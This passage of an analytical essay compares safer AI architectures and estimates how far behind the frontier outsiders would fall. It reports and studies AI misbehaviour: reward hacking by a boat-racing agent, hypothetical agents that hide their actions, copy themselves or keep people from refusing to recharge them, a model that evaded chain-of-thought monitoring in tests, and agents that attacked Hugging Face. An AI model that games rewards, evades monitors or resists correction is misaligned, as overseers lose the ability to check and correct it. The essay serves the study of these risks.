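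One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, since two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because their explanation predicted a failure they had not yet seen.

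The researchers picked the three circuits they explained by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several neurons that also do other things. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

The main objection to sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues report that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much, in both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. Better methods could reduce some of this waste, such as neurons that stop working during training. But Gao and colleagues believe that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way will be infeasible. An alignment tax this large would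 rule the design out for any company in the race and make it much harder for an outsider to catch up.

Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, but hope to train bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception.

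*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single connections in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models seemed to have their own explanations, far more than in the dense models. This suggests that sparse networks are readable beyond a few chosen circuits, though it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

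### Readable systems can still be dangerous

To spot a problem in an advanced agent, an inspector who can read its design or prove what it will do would still need a full account of which goals and side effects are unacceptable, and none of these designs supplies one. For example, a refrigerator controller that keeps vaccines at 15 °C is as easy to read as one that keeps them at 5 °C, and a verifier could even prove that it never strays from 15 °C. An inspector will notice the problem only by knowing what temperature vaccines need.

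Finding a flaw by reading a system does not fix it either. Gao and colleagues found the flaw in the bracket circuit and used it to fool the model, including with a misleading comment in the code. An attacker with the same access could do this too. To make the model safer, someone would have to retrain it or avoid giving it long lists.

Conversely, people can use a system safely without understanding how it works inside. Even if the neural network that runs the refrigerator were opaque, the vaccines would be safe as long as the override worked and the world model was right. Such protection is strongest when the system has few ways to affect the world, unlike the agents that most worry safety researchers.

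Inspectors also need to know where to look. The circuit for quotation marks was easy to recognise because the researchers had chosen the task and knew the right answer. They would have no such task to guide a search for a form of deception that nobody has foreseen.

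## Whether world models, trial-and-error learners and neurosymbolic systems would be safer

Scientist AI and the provable or readable designs were conceived with safety as the starting point, in the hope that they would remain capable enough to be useful. Most researchers who have left frontier developers to build something different started from capability. According to the publication Transformer, they believe that human minds have some basic ingredient of intelligence that a transformer can never acquire from text alone. Yann LeCun looks for it in a model of how the world works, David Silver in learning from experience, and Yuan Cao in explicit concepts that a system can rearrange. Safety was not the main reason for any of these designs, so each could turn out safer or more dangerous than the frontier recipe.

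OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race. The agent is a convenient test case for world models, trial-and-error learners and neurosymbolic systems.

### Planning with a world model

LeCun's design is built on JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a set of notes on LeCun's paper of the same name, describes how it works. One encoder turns a video frame from the boat race into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for a frame from one second later. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the error. The predictor never has to redraw the scene, so the encoders can discard the ripples on the water and keep the boats' positions and speeds. Training must also stop the encoders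 from giving every frame the same numbers, because the predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless.

To turn this into an agent, LeCun (2022) adds several modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts what each action would lead to. A cost module calculates the agent's "discomfort" in each predicted state, and an actor searches for the actions that keep it lowest. In simplified form, the actor starts from state s₀ and chooses actions a₀, a₁ and so on to minimise

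C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where sₖ₊₁ = W(sₖ, aₖ).

W is the world model and C is the cost. A trained "critic" estimates future costs. The approach already works for some short physical tasks. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the model, learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before.

This design puts the agent's basic goals in one place, the "intrinsic cost". The critic learns, but engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and LeCun wants it to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. Engineers could add a guardrail as another term in the cost, such as a large penalty for collisions. The actor would then reject a plan that led to a predicted collision before the boat had moved. LeCun (2023) calls such systems "objective-driven AI" and has presented them as controllable and steerable. Developers can train a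 language model to behave well, but it has no comparable part, and they cannot point to the parameters that encode its goals.

### The unsolved cost function

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of brain-like AI, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such an agent would work. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent kind or controllable. LeCun's paper suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity in this cost. For a robot, hunger means a low battery, so avoiding it gives the robot a reason to make sure people can never refuse to recharge it. Byrnes doubts that removing these terms would help, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell is easier to achieve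 with more power and resources.

LeCun has argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument applies even without such a drive, as long as a system has a goal and plans well enough to work out that control over its situation would help achieve it.

LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when people nearby are joyful. His paper describes these only briefly, so Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer might build them. People could rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 for things such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers would freeze the network inside the cost module. An agent could then score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

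Freezing the network also preserves its mistakes. If one plan in a million gets a wrongly low cost, a person comparing ten plans would almost never come across one, but a planner comparing ten million would find about ten. It would choose one of them if the error made it look better than every sound plan. The critic has a similar weakness, because it has to judge plans unlike any in its past experience. LeCun's claim is therefore more convincing for a guardrail against collisions, which engineers can define and test, than for one against harming people in general.

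*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, argues for a version of LeCun's agent with an "Altruism Controller". It concedes that the controller could fail and that the design is not provably safe, but argues that RLHF and Conjecture's cognitive emulation are not provably safe either. The comparison is fair, except that RLHF starts with a model that already imitates people, and LeCun's agent does not.

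Another possible defence of LeCun is that early proposals always leave out details. Byrnes replies by comparing LeCun's proposal to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should settle that question first. When a commenter on Byrnes's post said the missing piece seemed to be basically the whole alignment problem, Byrnes agreed.

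### Learning from experience

David Silver set out his programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that a system trained to imitate people cannot go far beyond what people already know. Their example of a better way is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Silver's new company intends to use no human examples at all. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn for itself.

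People training a chatbot often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an agent's actions. A language tutor's reward could be its student's exam results, and a fitness assistant's could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would state a goal, and a neural network would choose and combine the measurements. The agent would learn to maximise the resulting reward, and the user's feedback would gradually adjust the network.

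The boat shows what can go wrong with a measured reward and how developers usually fix it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a run lasts up to 90 seconds. Racing to the finish takes 60 seconds and earns 100 points from targets along the way, while circling among targets that keep reappearing earns 2 points a second. Circling for the whole run earns 180 points, so the agent circles. The developers add a bonus of 100 points for finishing, which raises the total for racing to 200. The agent then learns to circle for 30 seconds and race for 60, which earns 260 points but probably leaves it in last place. The developers could next reward its finishing position, and keep revising the reward until they found no more tricks.

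*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows how general this problem is. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. Suppose an agent can behave in any way, including at random, and its reward function ranks behaviour differently from one that captures what its designers want. The two can then be unhackable only if one of them gives all behaviour the same score. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of behaviours, but a general-purpose agent acting in the world would have far more options than a boat in a game.

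Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that correction by trial and error works today and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can predict the correction and plan around it, for example by concealing what it is doing. Correction can also come too late, because the agent plans using a learned estimate of future reward. If it wrongly estimates that copying itself to another computer will be rewarded, the true reward can correct that estimate only after the copy exists.

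Basing the reward on measurements doesn't remove the loopholes either. Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a fitness tracker could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker.

A commenter on the same post was inclined to think that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach very high capability. Commercial pressure would then help safety. But companies have the strongest reason to fix reward hacking when customers can see that it spoils the results, and Byrnes is most worried about an agent whose results look good.

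Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also argue that the time needed for real experiments, such as drug trials, would slow AI's ability to improve itself. This constraint would be weaker in mathematics and programming, where a system like AlphaProof can practise without waiting for physical experiments.

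### Rules joined to a neural network

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Cao believes that the human mind works by continually updating a graph of concepts and the relations between them. A language model can recombine what it learned, but its parameters stay fixed after training. Cao therefore wants to add a symbolic procedure that can change such a graph while the system runs.

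HOUDINI, another neurosymbolic system, prompted a forum discussion titled *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* HOUDINI searches for programs made from standard operations and trains neural networks to fill in the parts. To count the boats in a set of pictures, for example, a program could use the operation "map" to apply a boat detector to each picture and "fold" to add up the results. Those two steps are easy to follow, but the detector is still a neural network, and reading the program does not reveal what the detector counts as a boat.

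Belle and Marcus consider neurosymbolic AI the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly when people need explanations. How much this helps safety depends on which part makes the decisions. A rule against hitting the same target twice could stop the boat from circling, but only if the network recognises a target that disappears and comes back as the same one. If a language model chooses the goal and the plan while the rules only check its arithmetic, the system is about as safe as the language model.

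One participant in the forum discussion wrote that no known neurosymbolic architecture is meaningfully safer than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This is one person's judgement, though nobody in the discussion offered a counterexample. The same person called the lack of alignment research on neurosymbolic systems a big mistake, so there may be no known safer design partly because few people have looked for one.

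### The designs compared

| | Frontier recipe | World-model planner | Learner from experience | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where goals come from | Imitation of human text, then rewards | A cost function | Measured rewards, adjusted by users | Usually a language model, plus written rules |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Partly, in the chain of thought | Only by translating abstract states | Perhaps not at all | The rules and graph, but not the networks |
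| How people specify behaviour | Instructions in ordinary language, backed by training | Terms in the cost function | A reward function and feedback | Instructions and rules |
| How much safety research carries over | Nearly all | Work on rewards and on the insides of networks | The same | Most work on language models |

The last row matters because Byrnes estimates that more than 90 per cent of AGI safety researchers focus on language models. Methods that rely on written instructions or reasoning would be of little use for an agent that never learned a language. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that familiar failures would return in the next generation of designs, because engineers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. He also doubts that using AI systems to help supervise others would work well for these designs. If one of them suddenly overtook language models, safety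 researchers would have to start much of their work again.

### What human text supplies

Adam Marblestone thinks language models may be safer than brain-inspired systems. He told the publication Transformer that the values language models absorb from text are close to something developers can adjust to be "honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from rewards doesn't start with those values. Marblestone thinks people may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised language models first.

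Byrnes expects future AI to be much more like Silver's agents, but he explains why text has this effect. When a certain word comes next in the pretraining text, training makes a language model more likely to produce that word itself, so the model comes to imitate what people write. An agent that learns from experience doesn't automatically copy what it observes. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. In the same way, it could learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind.

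A language model asked to win the boat race can probably interpret the request correctly, because it was trained on human writing about races, most of which treats winning as finishing first. The agent that learned from points had no information about the purpose of a race. However, if developers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the same points, they would reward it for circling too.

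Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the argument for whole agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to observe, plan and act, and stores its goals as text. People can therefore read its goals and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires, much as they would predict a person's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this helps with misspecified rewards, goal misgeneralization, and systems that people cannot interpret. They think that, if AGI arrives, the rise of language agents should lower the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by roughly a factor of ten.

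That estimate dates from 2023, when language agents were mostly chatbots inside simple programs. It assumes that the written goal guides the agent. But a model trained since then on millions of rewarded attempts at tasks may also have tendencies that aren't written in any file.

The argument also covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of the AI. A critic objected that an AI that is easier to align is also more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini shares many of the critic's concerns but replies that the original claim was not about misuse.

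Bengio draws the opposite lesson from imitation, so Scientist AI is meant to learn from human text without picking up human goals. He and Marblestone could both be right, since they are comparing language models with different alternatives. Human values may be a better starting point than a reward written in code, and a predictor with no goals may be better than either.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

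In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations described a second advantage of language models in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that a monitor, usually another AI system, can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models that cheat often write down that they are cheating. A language model that had learned to circle in the boat race might write that circling scores more than finishing, but the original agent produced only steering commands.

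On hard tasks, transformers have to reason in writing because of their architecture. Information moves up through the layers, and results at the top cannot return to the bottom within a single pass. A model with 60 layers can therefore take at most 60 sequential steps before it produces a token. To build on the result, it has to write tokens and read them back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't have to.

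This falls well short of a guarantee. A model could write down harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part within its layers, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also listed ways developers could lose the advantage. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in clear English. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good can make the text a less accurate record of how it reached its decision. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

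To detect such losses, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade a chain of thought's legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes enough of the reasoning for the reader to reach the same answer. A legible chain of thought can still have poor coverage if it omits an important step.

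### Reasoning without words

By late 2026 frontier models had moved closer to the designs that Marblestone considers more dangerous. Transformer attributes much of their recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Byrnes expects callous behaviour to increase as reinforcement learning contributes more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were language models, so values absorbed from human text did not prevent serious misconduct. But nobody has built an equally capable agent without training it on human text, so it is unknown whether such an agent would have behaved better or worse.

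OpenAI reported a decline in readable reasoning when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Gizmodo reported that the model's safety documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* adds that monitorability was lower at most output lengths.

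Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But if the flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, some of the improvement could come from its reasoning revealing less. OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. It thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the claim that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. It also concluded that auditors need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

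Part of the concern is about Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that part of the network is a "looped transformer", which passes its results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. A 60-layer model that runs a block of 20 layers four times can take 120 sequential steps between written tokens, instead of 60. OpenAI has not published figures like these for Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the 2025 paper on monitoring, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, so looping may not be the main cause of the decline.

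Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if early reports of the design were true. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors could copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Investigators had relied heavily on written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

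Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If those savings held at the frontier, a developer that refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. This alignment tax would be much smaller than that of OpenAI's sparse transformers, but still heavy in a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Kokotajlo wants it to include precise technical specifications, because other developers might go further even if OpenAI does not.

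## Whether an alternative could catch up

The case for building outside the race assumes that outsiders can finish a safer system before frontier systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Their design may need more computing power to reach the same capability, which would make it slower and more expensive to build. Outsiders also have less money to buy computing power, and frontier developers keep improving their own systems in the meantime.

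### From a penalty to a delay

One calculation can combine all three. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the computing power behind frontier models grows 5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose an alternative design needs P times as much computing power as the frontier recipe, and its builders' budget is B times smaller. They then reach any given capability

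ln(P × B) / ln(g)

years after the frontier does, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. A design that needs 100 times the computing power trails by ln 100 / ln 15, or about 1.7 years, if budgets are equal. If its builders also have a budget 100 times smaller, it trails by 3.4 years.

| Shortfall in effective compute (P × B) | 5-fold growth a year | 15-fold growth a year | 30-fold growth a year |
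|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |

Faster growth shortens the delay, but this doesn't help the outsiders, because the frontier also becomes dangerous sooner. If the delay stays constant, they never catch up. If a frontier system became dangerous at the start of 2029, outsiders 3.4 years behind would reach the same capability in mid-2032. To arrive first, they must grow faster than the frontier, do their job with less capability, or hope that frontier development stops.

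Even a constant delay depends on generous assumptions, mainly that the outsiders' budget grows as fast as the frontier's and that they can reuse general improvements in algorithms. If their budget grew 5-fold a year but they could use none of the new algorithms, the 3.4-year delay would grow by almost five months every year. If they could use every new algorithm but their budget stayed the same, it would grow by about seven months a year. The formula also assumes that P is the same at every scale and that more computing power can always make up for a worse design.

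The growth rates are round numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes estimates of 4.1-fold a year for the computing power behind notable models and 2.83-fold for algorithms. Together these give growth of about 11.6-fold a year, which would lengthen the delay from 3.4 to 3.8 years.

The frontier may also speed up as AI systems do more of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this feedback could keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though they think the figure is rising. Outsiders can use the same AI assistants if developers sell them,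 but not the models that developers keep for themselves. If frontier algorithms improved 12-fold a year while the outsiders' improved 3-fold, the shortfall in effective compute would quadruple every year.

### What other architectures cost

In 2022 the evidence favoured the transformer. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer gained the most from scale, though it was not always the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, did well when small but lost ground as it grew. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. Roughly tripling its size improved its score on predicting text by only 2.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the standard transformer.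 A design that looks competitive in a small test may therefore perform much worse than the transformer at the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the LSTM, the recurrent network that many language models used before the transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that it would need 352 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the algorithmic progress they could reconstruct. Most of the other innovations they tested each reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

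The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. If it is roughly right, outsiders could gain more from a single new architecture than from years of small refinements. But the architecture's advantage may be hard to see in a small experiment, so a group without much computing power could discover one as important as the transformer and abandon it.

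The result also suggests a lower growth rate in the formula. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which widened as budgets grew. Progress was much slower when later transformers were compared with earlier ones. This would put outsiders nearer the 5-fold column of the table, where delays are longest.

However, Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is a small transformer, so an outsider could make this kind of progress. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the shift to models that reason step by step, which other researchers consider equivalent to a 10-fold increase in computing power for pretraining.

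More recent architectures have matched or beaten the transformer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared two models with about 7 billion parameters. One was Olmo 3, a transformer in which three-quarters of the attention layers use only nearby text. The other replaced those layers with a modern kind of recurrent layer. This hybrid predicted web text as well as Olmo 3 after 35 per cent less training, and matched its score on a general knowledge test after 49 per cent less. It was slightly worse at code and general questions after pretraining, but overtook Olmo 3 in both after a further stage of training. Merrill and colleagues project that the advantage will grow with model size, but their range of uncertainty for a budget of 10²² operations includes the possibility of no advantage.

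*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from hybrids. It compared six of them with a transformer in which every attention layer covered the whole text. The models were much smaller, with at most about 480 million parameters outside the word embeddings. All seven designs predicted ordinary text almost equally well. They differed mainly in how quickly they learned to use long texts, and even that gap shrank with more training. The two studies used different baselines and mixtures of layers, so both results could be right.

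Recurrence itself is not necessarily a handicap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern relative of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer for the same computing power.

Scientist AI changes the training objective, so diffusion language models may be a closer comparison. A diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens, often several at once, instead of predicting the next token. An earlier study concluded that diffusion models need about 16 times as much computing power to train as next-token models. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this conclusion (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*).

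The earlier scoring method, which scores a model as if it filled in tokens in random order, gave a penalty of 17.8. The models never work that way in practice, and scoring them in the order they actually use reduced the penalty to 12.8. Switching to a more efficient network that generates text in blocks of 32 tokens reduced it to 7.8, and using blocks of four reduced it to 3.0. A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so part of this reduction comes from making the design more like next-token prediction.

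The next table converts these penalties into delays, assuming equal budgets and 15-fold growth.

| Design | Computing power needed, compared with a transformer trained to predict the next token | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM at 2023 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 times | 2.2 years |
| Diffusion, original estimate | 16 times | 1 year |
| Diffusion, blocks of 32 (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8 times | 9 months |
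| Diffusion, blocks of 4 (Wang and colleagues) | 3.0 times | 5 months |
| Olmo Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | 0.51 to 0.65 times | 2 to 3 months ahead |

OpenAI's sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as standard transformers, would be 1.7 to 2.6 years behind. The diffusion results show that early estimates of a new design's compute penalty can be much too high, because engineers have had years to refine the transformer and little time to refine its rival. But Wang and colleagues measured their penalties at 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the 2023 budgets that Gundlach and colleagues consider, so the figures might change at frontier scale.

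Nobody has published a figure for how much extra compute Scientist AI would need to match a standard model. Its supporters cannot yet say whether it would need none, like the hybrids, or more, like the sparse networks.

### The money outsiders have

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio. Its later funding from Canada and Germany could add up to roughly $200 million. A Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions of dollars.

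Companies pursuing other designs have raised more. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised over $1 billion. AMI Labs did so without any plans to generate revenue, according to the publication Transformer. World Labs, a world-model startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Unreasonable Labs, which builds neurosymbolic systems, raised only $13.5 million.

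These sums are tiny beside the capital spending of about $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about 20,000 times LawZero's $35 million. The ratio exaggerates how hard it would be to catch up, because much of the spending pays for data centres that serve customers and will last for years.

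The cost of a single frontier model is a better yardstick. If that cost is, for illustration, $3.5 billion, LawZero's original $35 million is 100 times too small, which adds 1.7 years to any delay from the design itself. If LawZero also spent all of the government money on computing power for one model, the gap would shrink to about 15-fold and the added delay to one year. If AMI Labs spent its $1 billion the same way, the added delay would be only about six months.

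All of these groups also have to pay staff and run many smaller experiments before they can risk everything on one large model. A single round of funding doesn't last, either. If the computing power behind a frontier model grows 5-fold a year, a group that could afford a third of it this year can afford only about a fifteenth next year, unless chips become cheaper or the group raises more money.

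Some outsiders have to buy data as well. World-model companies need video, ideally filmed from a person's point of view during everyday tasks, because the text used to train language models isn't enough. Some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

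### MIRI's search for a different route

Outsiders can also fail before a lack of computing power stops them. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align. It wanted a practical alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all neural networks.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that this project had largely failed. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

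The catch-up formula doesn't apply to such a project, because a design that doesn't exist yet has no penalty to measure. MIRI lacked a working idea, and nobody can predict how long it takes to find one. Because of MIRI's nondisclosure policy, other researchers can learn little from its failure about which approaches to avoid.

The attempt is weak evidence against less radical designs, because it was one small group trying to replace the foundations of modern AI, whereas LawZero, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence all want to keep neural networks. It is stronger evidence that a plausible argument for a safer design may not lead to a system, even when capable people have years to work on it.

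### Reusing the frontier recipe

Bengio's main reply is that Scientist AI can build on existing work. He told Wiblin that it can reuse the transformer, gradient descent, much of the same data, and current advances in memory and scaling. If he is right, the assumption that outsiders can reuse general improvements is realistic for Scientist AI. It is less realistic for a world model that needs new data, and least realistic for a project like MIRI's.

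LawZero can't copy everything frontier developers do, because they don't publish all they learn and consequence invariance rules out much of their reinforcement learning. LawZero also has to convert a vast amount of text into the new format, and it has not reported what this costs.

Bengio thinks the design might even be more capable than current models, because a system that learns what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition makes companies concentrate on small changes to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the design works better. Bengio and colleagues have since published the mathematics, and they say that competitive performance depends on separate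 assumptions from those behind the safety theorem.

LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The comparison would give the first estimate of P for Scientist AI. Given how the Performer and the LSTM scaled, LawZero would need to repeat it at several sizes to see whether the penalty grows.

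### Raising money faster than the frontier

Good ideas also attract money. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised billions on their founders' reputations and the promise of their ideas, without a product to sell. A convincing small model could help LawZero raise similar funding.

However, to close a 100-fold gap in three years while frontier budgets grow 5-fold a year, the outsiders' budget would have to grow about 23-fold a year. The Canadian and German money would increase LawZero's total funding nearly 7-fold, only slightly more than frontier budgets grow in one year.

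A company or government with far more money could adopt the design instead. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might bet on a different method, and Bengio found this plausible. Bengio also thinks that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. A backer with a budget as large as a frontier developer's would remove the delay caused by lack of money, but not the delay caused by the design. If the backer were itself a frontier developer, the safer system would no longer come from outside the race.

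In January 2026 Bengio was increasingly confident that the work could succeed "in a reasonable number of years", early enough to make a difference (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). When Wiblin raised the possibility that it would come too late, Bengio answered that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try the idea even without a guarantee. This is a good reason to fund Scientist AI as a hedge, but it doesn't make success in time more likely.

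### Doing a smaller job

A system that only monitors other AI systems may not need to match them in every task. A guardrail can recognise that an agent is about to delete a company's backups without being able to write the company's software. Suppose Scientist AI needed 3 times as much computing power as the frontier recipe, and LawZero had a fifteenth of a frontier developer's budget. LawZero would then have a forty-fifth of the effective compute and be about 1.4 years behind. Its guardrail would still keep up with the frontier if judging an agent's actions took only a forty-fifth of the effective compute needed to build the agent.

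Nobody knows whether that fraction is realistic. It is probably easier to achieve for obvious dangers, such as a command that erases a disk, than for a subtle flaw that a skilled agent has hidden in a long program. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors wrote that the guardrail should be at least as capable as the system it checks, which would make it hard to use a smaller model. LawZero could start with narrow, well-understood harms and accept that its guardrail would miss others.

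The guardrail also does nothing about agents whose developers don't use it. In its other uses, Scientist AI still faces Gwern Branwen's objection that people will prefer agents to advisers. A commenter on Wiblin's interview made a similar point by comparing two armies, one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim and one whose AI fires the gun. A penalty measured by how well a model predicts text doesn't include the disadvantage of advising rather than acting.

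### Waiting for the frontier to stop

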